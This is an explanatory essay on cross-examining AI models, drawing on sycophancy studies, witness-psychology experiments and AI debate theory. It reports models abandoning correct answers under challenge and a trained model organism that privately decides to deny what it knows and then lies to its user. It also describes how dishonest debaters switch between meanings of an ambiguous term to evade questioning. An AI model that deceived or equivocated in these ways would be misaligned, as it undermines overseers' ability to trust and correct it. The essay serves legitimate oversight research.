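# Does cross-examining AI models extract truth or manufacture agreement?

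## Questioning an AI system and measuring whether it helps

Cross-examination is questioning that tests an account already given, usually by someone with reason to doubt it. Courts have long used it to test witnesses, but the law of evidence restricts it because a badly put question can change what a witness says as easily as it can bring out the truth. Researchers and developers now question language models for much the same reasons. They want to check an answer, catch a lie, or find out whether a model has picked up an aim that nobody intended. The overseer is the person or model asking the questions. What the overseer learns depends on whether the facts or the wording of the question determined the model's reply.

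Suppose an overseer asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model correctly answers Canberra. The overseer writes "Are you sure?", and the model apologises and changes its answer to Sydney. The same question could also lead a model that first answered Sydney to change its answer to Canberra. Overseers usually ask because they don't know the answer, in which case they can't tell whether the model has corrected a mistake or abandoned a correct answer.

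An apology doesn't reliably show that a model has changed its answer. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged 14 models. A third of the replies included an apology, but in 59% of those the model kept its original claim. Some answers would also have changed without a challenge, because a model can answer the same question differently on a second try. To account for this, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed each conversation with the challenge deleted and counted only the difference between the two versions. On long arithmetic problems, one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed up to 26% of its answers without being challenged.

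Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) describes it in terms of evidence, as dropping a correct answer because the user pushed back, even though the pushback contained nothing new. The question "Are you sure?" contains no argument, but *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) argues that it still hints at a mistake, because a user who agreed would be unlikely to ask again. That inference is sensible in ordinary conversation, but it fails when an overseer routinely challenges every answer, because a challenge is then equally likely whether the answer is right or wrong.

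Training probably accounts for much of the tendency to agree. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the language model learns to produce what the reward model scores highly. If raters prefer replies that agree with them, this process rewards agreement. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work that found this preference in both human raters and reward models. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reviews studies in which some kinds of sycophancy grew stronger after RLHF, but those studies often left it unclear whether the reward, the optimisation or both were responsible.

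### Who questions whom, and what for

In debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge, who is a person or a weaker model, decides which to accept. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran debates mostly with human debaters standing in for more capable AI systems. The debaters had read a long story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short verified quotations. In each round the judge could question either side, explain how the case looked so far or demand that one side prove a point, and then chose whether to continue. Each debater therefore faced questions from the judge and attacks from an opponent who knew the same story.

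In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge does all the questioning. The expert's answer was wrong half the time in these experiments. Judges chose correctly in 74% of human consultancies, compared with 84% of human debates. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which raters can't tell true outputs from false ones, so training rewards a model for sounding truthful. A consultant defending a false answer is also trying to sound truthful. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that ordinary chatbot use has a similar structure, with one person questioning one model about an answer it is defending. Unlike the consultant, however, the chatbot isn't assigned a wrong answer half the time.

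In direct interrogation, a questioner asks a model about its own conduct, knowledge or aims. There is no opposing model, and often no record to check the answers against. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained models to hide particular behaviours and then asked the models about them. For example, they asked one model whether it deliberately fabricated academic citations. They also asked control questions about behaviours the models did not have.

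An overseer may question a model to get a better answer, in which case the questioning helps if the final answer is right more often than the first. In debate and consultancy, the questioner more often wants to expose an inconsistency to the judge. This can work even if the model never gives up its false answer, as long as the judge stops believing it. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) separates such cases from those in which the answer itself changes. Since a judge's verdict doesn't change the answer, its accuracy is measured by how often the judge accepts a false answer and how often the judge rejects a true one. A questioner may also seek an admission, such as "I fabricated the citation", which is valuable only for what it proves about the model's behaviour.

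### When a challenge raises accuracy

Let *a* be the share of questions that the model answers correctly before questioning. The break rate *b* is the share of those correct answers that become wrong after questioning, and the repair rate *r* is the share of initially wrong answers that become correct. Correct answers that survive make up *a*(1 − *b*) of all questions, and repaired ones add (1 − *a*)*r*, so

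accuracy afterwards = *a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*r*.

Subtracting *a* leaves a change of (1 − *a*)*r* − *ab*. Questioning therefore helps only if (1 − *a*)*r* is greater than *ab*, which rearranges to

*a* < *r* / (*r* + *b*).

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives the same formula using the terms "cave rate" and "correction rate". Earlier, *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) similarly separated a model's chance of keeping a correct answer from its chance of fixing a wrong one. The formula is an accounting identity, so it holds exactly for any set of questions where both the first and second answers were recorded.

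Take an invented model that abandons 10% of its correct answers under challenge and repairs 30% of its wrong ones. Its break-even accuracy is 0.30 / 0.40, or 75%. Over 1,000 questions, at four levels of difficulty:

| Right before | Broken | Repaired | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 60 | 120 | 660 |
| 750 | 75 | 75 | 750 |
| 800 | 80 | 60 | 780 |
| 950 | 95 | 15 | 870 |

This model repairs wrong answers at three times the rate it breaks right ones, so its replies do depend on the truth. Challenging it still lowers its accuracy if it was right more than 75% of the time to begin with, because it then has more than three times as many right answers to break as wrong ones to repair. For a model with initial accuracy *a* to break even, its repair rate must be *a*/(1 − *a*) times its break rate, which Reitich calculates as 3 times at 75% accuracy and 19 times at 95%. Since no repair rate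 can exceed 100%, questioning a model that is 95% accurate makes it less accurate whenever it breaks more than about one correct answer in nineteen. Routinely asking "Are you sure?" may well hurt a better model even if it helped a weak one.

If a model choosing among *k* options is equally likely to abandon any answer, right or wrong, and picks its new answer at random from the others, its repair rate is its break rate divided by *k* − 1. The rule then gives a break-even accuracy of 1/*k*, which is the accuracy of random guessing. Changing answers at random therefore helps only a model that does worse than chance.

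The total score doesn't show any of this. Reitich goes back to an older result in which GPT-4, asked to correct its own work on 200 school mathematics problems, fell from 191 right to 183. It could have fixed none of its nine wrong answers and spoiled eight right ones, fixed all nine and spoiled seventeen, or done anything in between. Only a record of each answer before and after could show which happened. The remedy depends on this, because a model that fixes nothing needs a different one from a model that fixes every mistake but spoils too many right answers.

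A model's *b* and *r* also depend on how long its replies can be and what the challenge says. Lee found that the same challenge slightly lowered one small model's accuracy when replies were limited to 96 tokens (words or parts of words), but raised it by 5.7 points when the limit was 1,024. A challenge such as "I think it's Sydney. Are you sure?" is a leading question, meaning that it suggests the answer the questioner wants. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) found that on short factual questions, models tended to follow an answer the user supplied, whether it was right or wrong. A high repair rate achieved by supplying the right answer is of little use to an overseer, who would have to know the answer already.

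An overseer who lacks the answers can still estimate both rates on similar questions with known answers, and then decide whether to challenge at all. But the overseer can't use the rates to determine whether a particular answer is right. In the 800 row of the table, questioning changes 140 answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and 80 of those end up wrong.

### What an admission proves

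When the overseer wants an admission, the quantity to look at is the likelihood ratio:

P(admits | did it) / P(admits | did not).

The likelihood ratio of a confession is the probability that the model admits the act if it committed it, divided by the probability that it admits the act if it did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the odds form of Bayes' theorem as posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model cheated on a test, which is odds of 1 to 9. If models that cheated admit it 60% of the time and models that didn't cheat falsely confess 6% of the time, the ratio is 10, so a confession raises the odds to 10 to 9 and the probability to about 53%. If both kinds of model confess 90% of the time, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 10%, so the confession is not evidence of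 cheating.

In *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm*, Russano, Meissner and colleagues (2005) measured how often guilty and innocent people confess. Students worked on logic problems beside an actor who, in some sessions, asked for forbidden help. The experimenter then accused every student of sharing answers and asked for a signed confession. Without any tactics to encourage confession, 46% of the guilty and 6% of the innocent signed, a ratio of 7.67. When the experimenter played down the offence and offered a deal, 87% of the guilty and 43% of the innocent signed, and the ratio fell to 2.02. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, a confession raises the probability of guilt to 88% in the first condition and 67% in the second. The ratios are imprecise because each group had only about 37 students, so 6% is just two people.

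Although pressure made confessions weaker evidence of guilt, it made refusals to confess stronger evidence of innocence. Starting from the same even odds, a student who refused to sign was still guilty with probability 36% when the experimenter used no tactics, and 19% when he used both. An overseer who plans to press a model hard should therefore decide beforehand which of the two replies to count as evidence.

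The ratio also depends on which two possibilities the overseer is comparing. If careless and malicious models would admit to deleting a file equally often, a model's admission can be strong evidence that it deleted the file but no evidence that it meant harm.

To estimate the ratio for an AI system, researchers need models whose conduct is already known. They build these models, called model organisms, by deliberately training them to have a known flaw or secret, so that others can test detection methods on them. Even then, the numerator can be hard to pin down, because a model may have learned to produce a denial without holding any hidden belief that it could confess. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. They looked at seven existing families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of the models held the beliefs they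 were supposed to be hiding.

### Suggestible and strategic witnesses

The model that swaps Canberra for Sydney acts like a suggestible witness. It conceals nothing, but changes its answer because the overseer doubts it. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* compares this to the way people, especially young children, can alter their memories to fit what others suggest. A strategic witness instead chooses its replies to protect a false account. One of Cooney and colleagues' models had learned to believe that its user was female, and it used feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence into French. When asked directly whether the user was a man or a woman, it wrote in its private reasoning that it knew but should deny knowing, then told the user that it had no information about their gender.

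Questions can lead a suggestible model to a wrong answer, so most of the safeguards concern how the questioner asks them. The questioner can avoid hinting at the wanted answer, challenge right and wrong answers in the same way, rerun the conversation without the challenge, and give the model room to work through the problem. These safeguards do little against a strategic model, which would deny its secret however neutral the wording. Pressing harder might make it drop the denial, but the same pressure produces false confessions from a suggestible model. A questioner who doesn't know which kind of model is answering has reason to doubt both admissions and denials.

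Zhang and colleagues propose counting a check as evidence only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it, whatever the model says. Their example is a conference schedule that a model claims is free of conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once, then draws requirements at random and checks each against the original records. If the list has *J* requirements and at least one fails, each draw finds a conflict with probability at least 1/*J*. This guarantee is weak for long lists. With a hundred requirements and a single conflict, one correctly executed check misses it 99 times in 100. The method also needs a claim that breaks down into checkable parts and records that the model can't alter, and a model's account of its own aims usually has neither.

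## Experiments on cross-examined human witnesses

The best-known defence of cross-examination comes from the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, who called it the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". His treatise on evidence first appeared in 1904, and American judges still repeat the phrase. Epstein (2007), in *The Great Engine That Couldn't*, counted 411 hits for it in a database of state and federal decisions. In *Watkins v. Sowders* (1981), the US Supreme Court drew on Wigmore when it held that cross-examination was enough to test an eyewitness who identifies a suspect.

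Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne (2012) write in *Disorder in the courtroom?*, a review of research on child witnesses, that many lawyers believe a truthful witness has nothing to fear from cross-examination. Fogliati and Bussey point out in *The effects of cross-examination on children's reports of neutral and transgressive events* that reforms for child witnesses left cross-examination largely alone, partly because of the assumption that it promotes truthful testimony.

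A cross-examining lawyer, however, asks questions to win. Zajac and colleagues say the lawyer aims to get the witness to agree with facts that suit the case and to discredit whatever doesn't suit it. Legal textbooks warn against open questions because they let the witness add something damaging, so most questions in cross-examination are leading. If Wigmore is right, questions chosen to win must still move answers towards the truth more often than away from it. A court can rarely check whether they do, because nobody there knows for certain what happened, but experimenters can check because they staged the event.

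### Children

In 2003 the psychologists Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne published an experiment in which they took five- and six-year-olds on a surprise trip to a police station. Six weeks later, an interviewer asked each child to describe the trip and then asked four yes-or-no questions. Eight months later the children watched a video of that interview, and an interviewer tried to talk them out of all four answers, whether right or wrong. According to Zajac and colleagues, the script for this borrowed heavily from court transcripts. The interviewer first had the child confirm an answer, such as having tried on handcuffs, and then asked leading, muddled or irrelevant questions ("The handcuffs would have been pretty heavy, were they?"). Finally the interviewer gave a reason for not believing the child, for example that somebody had told the child to say it.

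Under this questioning, 85% of the children changed at least one answer and 33% changed all of them. They changed right answers as readily as wrong ones, and their accuracy afterwards was statistically indistinguishable from 50%, which is what guessing gives on yes-or-no questions. The same was true of the many children who had answered everything correctly the first time. Those children had no wrong answers to correct, so their break rate was also near 50%.

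The procedure did less damage to nine- and ten-year-olds. Zajac and Hayne (2006), in *The negative effect of cross-examination style questioning on children's accuracy*, found that these older children changed wrong answers more often than right ones, so their replies depended partly on what had happened. They still abandoned 43% of their right answers, and their overall accuracy fell. If children abandon right answers at that rate, even correcting every wrong answer would raise accuracy only for those who started with less than 70% of their answers right.

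Children tend to lose some accuracy when they answer the same questions twice, so O'Neill and Zajac asked some children the original plain questions again instead of cross-examining them. This control is much like replaying a model's conversation with the challenge deleted. Zajac and colleagues report that accuracy fell in both groups, but several times more after cross-examination. The long delay didn't explain the larger fall either. In another experiment, children cross-examined within three days of their first interview did as badly as those who waited eight months.

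That experiment also had a third interview, a week after the cross-examination. An adult who had been on the trip but had not previously questioned the children asked the original questions again, and accuracy returned to its initial level. Most of the children had apparently gone along with the cross-examiner while still remembering what had happened.

Some children, though, keep making a false claim that they agreed to make in an earlier interview. *Lie for Me* (Hritz and Ceci, 2021) describes a pilot study in which 54 children aged 6 to 11 watched a chemistry show. An interviewer later asked them, as a favour, to say that the chemist had broken a test tube, which had not happened, and 34 did. About a week later, a second interviewer told the children that the first had made mistakes and asked them to report only what they had really seen. About a third of the 34 repeated the accusation,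 and five children now said they had watched the tube break. Two children who had not made the accusation in the first interview made it in the second, so the earlier request may not explain every error.

One experiment with real lawyers had a more encouraging result. Interviewers first made false suggestions to children aged three to five, and three months later experienced trial attorneys questioned 12 of them without a script. Zajac and colleagues report that many of the children who had come to believe the suggestions gave accurate answers under cross-examination, although the improvement was not statistically significant. The sample was very small, but an improvement makes sense, because when children start with many false beliefs, a changed answer is more likely to be a correction.

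In one set of transcripts from real trials, 75% of sexual abuse complainants aged 5 to 13 changed at least one part of their testimony during cross-examination, and some withdrew the allegation altogether. Because no one knows what actually happened to those children, no one can tell which changes corrected errors and which introduced them.

### Adults, and the wording of the question

Valentine and Maras (2011), in *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, showed 22 students a video of a staged theft. Some watched alone. Others watched in pairs and discussed it afterwards, unaware that they had seen slightly different versions, and their accounts became more alike. About four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined all the students using ordinary courtroom techniques. The barrister knew that changes to four particular answers would help the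 fictitious client. 73% of the witnesses changed at least one of those answers and 14% changed three, but nobody changed all four.

Statement accuracy fell by 26%, and witnesses changed both right and wrong answers. The students who had watched alone began with more accurate accounts than the pairs, but after cross-examination the two groups were equally accurate. Since accuracy fell overall, the uncontaminated witnesses probably lost their advantage, rather than the others recovering the truth. The experiment was small, and the barrister cross-examined every witness, leaving no comparison group, so some of the fall may be due to forgetting over the four weeks.

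The grammar of the questions may be part of the problem. Kebbell, Evans and Johnson (2010) showed adults a video of an assault, then questioned them about it. Some were asked simple questions, while others were asked questions like "Is it not true that the woman did not go into the house?" The second group's answers were 41% less accurate.

Two experiments at the University of Warwick, published in 2022, compared several wordings, and their results complicate the picture. In the first, 181 adults watched a six-minute sequence of photographs of a woman stealing from a university department. They answered 20 yes-or-no questions about it and rated their confidence in each answer. Three to five days later, 151 of them answered 20 more questions about the same details, four in each of five forms. If the lockers in the photographs were blue, the forms worked like this:

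| Form | Example | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Is it right that the lockers were blue? | Yes |
| Negative | Is it not right that the lockers were blue? | No |
| Double negative | Is it not right that the lockers were not blue? | Yes |
| Leading | The lockers were purple, weren't they? | No |
| Leading with feedback | The same, and after a "no": most people said purple, and they're right, aren't they? | No |

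The other 30 adults answered only simple questions both times.

The cross-examined witnesses changed 32% of their initially right answers and 53% of their initially wrong ones. At those rates, questioning raises accuracy only if accuracy starts below about 62%, and these witnesses started at 77%. They changed 724 right answers to wrong and 369 wrong answers to right, which left accuracy at about 65%. But the control group, which was asked only simple questions, also lost accuracy, from 73% to 65%. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from forgetting over a few days or from answering twice. On the simple questions mixed into their test, the cross-examined witnesses scored 73%, against the control group's 65%. The researchers suggest that the strange questions made the witnesses check their memories more carefully.

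Witnesses did worse on negative and double-negative questions than on simple ones, but about as well on leading questions. Misunderstanding probably explains much of the trouble with negatives. Someone who remembers blue lockers and answers "yes" to the negative question in the table may well mean that they were blue, but the researchers had to score a bare "yes" as wrong. Witnesses took under 8 seconds on a simple question, about 10 on a negative one and nearly 14 on a double negative. They were also more accurate on negative questions when they added a description in their own words, which they rarely did. Some of the 724 broken answers may therefore not have been changes of mind.

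Half of the leading questions in this first experiment suggested the right answer and half the wrong one. Accuracy was 80% when the suggestion was right and 73% when it was wrong, so the suggestions had only a modest effect. Witnesses who rejected a suggestion then heard that most people had accepted it. Of those who had rejected a wrong suggestion, 11% gave in, compared with 28% of those who had rejected a right one, though the second figure is based on only 99 answers.

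The researchers wondered whether so many strange questions had made people suspicious, so in the second experiment, with 352 adults, they made 16 of the 20 questions in the later test simple. Negative questions again reduced accuracy, double negatives no longer did so reliably, and witnesses did better on leading questions than on simple ones. The last result is weaker than it looks because every leading question suggested a wrong answer, so a witness who distrusted the wording and said "no" was always right, regardless of memory.

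Leading questions with feedback produced the highest accuracy, but the analysis excluded 66 answers in which the witness had accepted the wrong suggestion at once and so never heard the feedback. In the remaining 255 cases, the witness had already answered correctly, and only 13 gave up the right answer. Accuracy was therefore about 95%, or about 75% if the 66 are counted as errors. The low 5% rate of giving up a right answer still suggests that few adults who have just answered correctly change their answer when a computer tells them once what most people said.

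In both experiments, people were more likely to change answers that they had doubted from the start. Witnesses who had been more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones were more likely to improve their accuracy in the second test. This would be expected if people under challenge give up the answers they are least sure of, which helps when those answers are wrong. However, the confidence measures explained a tenth or less of the differences between witnesses, so they would be a poor way to predict who will benefit. Confidence also depends on how the interviewer handles the witness. *Enhancing police interviews* (Cooke and Wheatcroft, 2026) found, in an experiment with 198 adults, that confidence in answers to strongly leading questions was higher after verbal instructions than after rapport-building.

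It isn't clear why leading questions did so little harm at Warwick when the trainee barrister's cross-examination did so much in Valentine and Maras's study. The Warwick researchers think the first test may have strengthened their witnesses' memories before anyone misled them. But Valentine and Maras also took statements straight after the video, so an early test can't be the whole explanation. Valentine and Maras's witnesses had four weeks to forget, and they faced a live advocate who knew which answers to attack and could keep attacking them. Leading questions on a screen can be worded the same way, but they lack that repeated pressure. Earlier experiments on leading questions disagree with one another, and some had only 10 to 20 people in each group.

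### Whether jurors can tell who is mistaken

Even if cross-examination makes a witness's answers less accurate, it might still help listeners by showing them whom to doubt. Lebensfeld and Smalarz (2022), in *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony*, tested this with witnesses who had tried to pick a culprit out of a lineup. Some were then told that they had chosen correctly. Such feedback makes mistaken witnesses sound more reliable than they are. In an earlier experiment by Wells and Bradfield (1998), all 352 participants picked an innocent man, because the gunman they had watched on security footage wasn't in the lineup. Those who were told "Good. You identified the actual suspect" became more certain and remembered having a better view of the gunman.

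Lebensfeld and Smalarz showed 128 evaluators testimony from accurate and mistaken witnesses, either with or without the cross-examination. Most of the witnesses conceded under cross-examination that the feedback might have influenced some or all of what they remembered. The questioning thus exposed a real defect in the evidence, but evaluators who watched it were no better at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones, possibly because both kinds of witness can honestly make the same concession. If they make it equally often, it doesn't help a juror decide whether a witness picked the right man.

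The prospect of cross-examination can make the juror's job even harder. Lebensfeld and Smalarz describe a 1981 experiment in which a "prosecutor" warned some witnesses to a staged theft that the other side would try to discredit them, and told them to rehearse their answers. Mistaken witnesses who had received this briefing were more confident under cross-examination than those who had not.

Epstein, a law professor who had defended clients in mistaken-identification cases, makes the corresponding argument from real trials. Of the first 70 convictions that DNA evidence overturned in the United States, 61 involved mistaken identification. An older collection of wrongful convictions includes a man who seventeen witnesses said had passed bad cheques, though he looked nothing like the real culprit. Leading questions are meant to expose weaknesses in testimony or character, and a sincere witness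 with a clear but false memory may show neither. These cases show that cross-examination is not a dependable safeguard, but they can't show how often it fails, because they leave out trials in which a lawyer exposed a mistaken eyewitness and the jury acquitted.

### Confessing to an accident

Some questioners want an admission instead of a retraction, and innocent people sometimes give one. *The Social Psychology of False Confessions* (Kassin and Kiechel, 1996) describes the classic experiment. Participants typed letters at a fast or slow pace while an actor, posing as another participant, read the letters aloud. The experimenters had told participants not to touch the ALT key. The computer then crashed, and the experimenter accused the participant of pressing the key. All the participants were innocent, and all denied it at first. The actor then said either that she had seen the participant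 hit the key or that she had not.

Overall, 69% of the participants signed a confession, and the actor's false claim raised the share who signed from 48% to 94%. Some participants came to believe they were guilty, and some invented details of how it had happened. Both were more common among those who had typed fast and heard the false claim than among those who had typed slowly and not heard it.

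Every participant's first denial was true, so the 69% is a break rate. Because nobody was guilty, the experiment has no repair rate to compare it with and can't show how well a confession indicates guilt. Russano and colleagues make this criticism, and add that anyone can hit a wrong key without noticing, so many participants may have been unsure whether they had. In their own experiment, described earlier, they accused students of deliberately sharing answers, and people know whether they have done that.

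Either tactic in that experiment, used alone, weakened a confession as evidence of guilt. When the experimenter offered a deal, 72% of the guilty and 14% of the innocent signed, and the likelihood ratio fell from 7.67 to 5.14. When the experimenter played down the offence and offered sympathy, 81% of the guilty and 18% of the innocent signed, and the ratio fell to 4.50. Innocent students who received sympathy reported more pressure to confess than those who did not (5.2 against 3.5 on a ten-point scale), but sympathy made no significant difference to the pressure guilty students reported.

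### Witnesses who lie

Nearly all the witnesses in the memory experiments were trying to tell the truth. A defender of Wigmore can reply that cross-examination is also meant for witnesses who aren't, and its history fits this reply. Epstein cites the historian John Langbein, who dates the regular use of defence lawyers in ordinary English criminal trials to the 1730s and explains their cross-examinations as a response to fraudulent evidence and corrupt witnesses. If the main purpose of cross-examination is to expose perjury, measuring how often honest students break under it is only a partial test of whether it works.

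In *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*, Fogliati and Bussey (2015) staged an event for 149 children in two age groups, averaging about six and nearly nine years old. They coached one group to report a wrongdoing the children had not seen, and another to deny one they had seen. A third group saw the wrongdoing and received no coaching. Each child then had a plain interview, followed by either a second plain interview or a cross-examination.

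Most of the coached children lied in the first interview. Cross-examination was then more effective at getting them to tell the truth than repeating the plain questions, as Wigmore would have predicted. It also led children in the third group to withdraw true accusations, and it made the children less accurate about neutral parts of the event.

Both results would follow if cross-examination made children abandon whatever they had said. Liars would end up telling the truth, and honest children would end up saying something false. A juror who sees a child recant therefore needs to know how much more often liars recant than honest children do. The same questioning could also make testimony more accurate in a court where most witnesses have been coached and less accurate where nearly all are sincere.

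A coached child is also a fairly easy liar to catch, because the child is repeating somebody else's story and has little to lose by dropping it. An adult who invented the story, rehearsed it and stands to gain from it may hold out better than an honest witness who is willing to admit doubt. The Warwick researchers wrote in 2022 that they knew of no published work on how deceptive or reluctant witnesses respond to these questions, evidently overlooking Fogliati and Bussey's work with children. Scripted questions about a staged event also don't reproduce everything a lawyer can do to a liar, such as producing a phone record that contradicts the story. And some people may decide not to lie in court because they expect to be cross-examined, an effect that an experiment can't measure if it recruits sincere witnesses and then surprises them with hostile questions.

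## Theory of cross-examination between AI debaters

Theorists of AI debate start by assuming a capable liar who is trying to win, a kind of witness that the experiments on people mostly left out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as an oversight method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and a team at OpenAI spent the second half of 2019 trying to make it work with people as the debaters. *Writeup* (2020), by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how the team used short but tricky physics questions. One debater honestly defended the right answer, the other defended a wrong one, and the judge didn't know enough physics to tell which was right. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. In the early free-form debates, even clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour weren't reliable.

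The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it or change the subject. To stop this, the team made the debaters narrow their dispute, round by round, to one small claim that the judge could assess. But a small claim is often ambiguous without the argument around it, and a debater can't define every term in 250 characters. The dishonest debater could use a vague term, wait to see which part of the argument the opponent attacked, and then choose the meaning that protected that part. The judge couldn't rule against a debater just for being vague, because the honest debater had the same character limit and was vague too.

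### The iceberg and the frozen copy

One question was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. The displacement does increase if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, but it stays the same if the phrase means the ice and air together. The water spills only if the displacement of the ice and air together increases. The argument therefore needs the first meaning for its premise to be true and the second for its conclusion to follow. The dishonest debater could switch between the two meanings depending on the attack. The honest debater could try to explain the switch, but this didn't reliably work within the character limit.

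Barnes and colleagues' remedy was to let the opponent question an earlier copy of the debater. The copy dates from the moment the debater made the claim, so it has no record of which part of the argument the opponent later attacked. The question and the answer can each be up to 200 characters. The exchange happens outside the main debate and takes none of the judge's time, but the opponent can show it to the judge in place of an argument. Courts similarly keep witnesses apart so that they can't fit their stories to each other's.

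Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team had to design substitutes, including an untested game in which each debater has a partner who waits outside the room and later answers questions without having seen the rest of the debate. Language models are easy to copy. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that one can run several copies of a model, or delete the earlier messages of the debate from its context before asking it a question.

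In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. If the copy consistently answers "only the ice", the honest debater quotes that answer and attacks the last step by arguing that the ice can displace more water without the total going up, so no water has to spill. If the copy consistently answers "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking. If the copy varies its answer between tries, the honest debater can show the judge an answer that conflicts with whatever the dishonest debater is now saying.

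The copy might also refuse to choose, or reply that neither reading is right. Barnes and colleagues hope that the honest debater could then rephrase the question, or quote the reply as proof of evasion. They don't prove that this works, and they expect that any dishonest strategy that beats the rule would mix evasion and inconsistency.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

Complexity theory sorts problems by the time or memory that a computer needs to solve them. To apply it to debate, theorists replace the human judge with a fast program, meaning one whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question (as its square or cube, for example, rather than doubling with every added symbol). PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. *AI safety via debate* proves that, if both sides play perfectly, debate before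 a fast judge can settle any problem in PSPACE. An example is whether the first player can force a win at Go with a limited number of turns. The judge could never search all possible games, but two perfect players can settle the question by playing a single game.

Suppose two debaters disagree about the result of a computation that runs for about a million steps (2²⁰). The dishonest debater claims a wrong result and has to state what the computer's memory held halfway through. At least one half of the computation must then contain an error. The honest debater picks a half that contains an error, the dishonest debater has to state what the memory held at the midpoint of that half, and the process repeats. After twenty rounds only one step is left, and the judge can check it.

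This works only if the contents of the memory are short enough to show the judge. If they aren't, the dishonest debater has to describe the midpoint loosely. A huge number of states may fit the description, some consistent with the first half of the computation and others with the second, but none with both. This is the iceberg trick again, and here the honest debater can't counter it by asking for a few clarifications. More generally, ordinary debate can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer can work out who wins under perfect play by trying every possible exchange in turn, with only enough memory to hold one transcript at a time.

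A frozen copy avoids the limit because it acts like an enormous document that nobody has to write out. The honest debater can ask it for any digit of the memory at any step. If the copy always gives the same answer to the same question, the dishonest debater has in effect committed itself to the whole computation in advance. The honest debater can then keep halving the section that contains the error, as before, until the two sides disagree about a single step that involves only a few digits. If the dishonest debater stands by those digits, the judge sees that the step is wrong, and if it changes one, the honest debater produces the copy's earlier answer.

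NEXP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. The proof may be exponentially long, so no judge could read it. But with cross-examination, one debater can commit to such a proof through its copies' answers, and the other can point to the place where it fails. NEXP includes all of PSPACE, and most computer scientists expect it to be larger. According to *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020), the result suggested that debate could support any correct answer that has an argument made of steps a person can individually understand, however long the argument is.

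The judge's share of the work can be very small. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that any problem debate can settle can be settled with the judge inspecting only about log *n* bits, where *n* is the length of the question. Doubling the question's length adds only a fixed number of bits.

### What the debaters have to know

The argument for NEXP assumes that each debater knows everything the other knows. The honest debater has to predict the frozen copy's answers, or at least how often it will give each one, to know which of an astronomical number of questions to ask. Barnes and colleagues meet this assumption by making the two debaters copies of the same model. Later work has kept the assumption. In the comments under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving wrote that some condition of this kind is necessary, and that a very different or stronger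 model could make arguments its opponent can't defend against. So the theory doesn't cover an overseer who uses a weak model to cross-examine a strong one, which is often the case that matters in practice.

The proof also gives both debaters unlimited computing power and assumes that they play perfectly. Barnes and colleagues suspected that perfect play might not exist under their rule. A debater has to be unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of itself, but it also has to agree with its own frozen copies. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are identical and teammates lose unless they make the same move. Any method one team uses to coordinate its moves is also available to the other team. Training under such a rule might never stabilize.

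### An honest debater whose answers vary

Barnes and colleagues' rules let a debater ask the copy the same question about ten times and show the judge the most useful answer. This helps the honest debater, although the dishonest one can do it too. If a copy gives some incriminating answer more than half the time, ten tries will almost certainly produce it.

Suppose an honest model means one definite thing, but 5% of its answers vary by chance. If the opponent asks the same question ten times and the answers are independent, the probability of at least one stray answer is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the opponent does this with five different questions, the chance of finding at least one contradiction rises to 92%. The judge sees only the answer the opponent chose and doesn't know how many consistent ones the opponent left out.

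How much a contradiction proves depends on how much more often a liar produces one. Imagine a dishonest debater whose copies pick between two meanings at random, so that half their answers conflict with whichever meaning it later relies on:

| The judge is shown | Honest, 5% stray answers | Dishonest, 50% conflicting | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conflicting answer, from one try | 5% | 50% | 10 |
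| A conflicting answer, picked from ten tries | 40% | 99.9% | 2.5 |
| At least three conflicting answers in ten | 1.2% | 94.5% | 82 |

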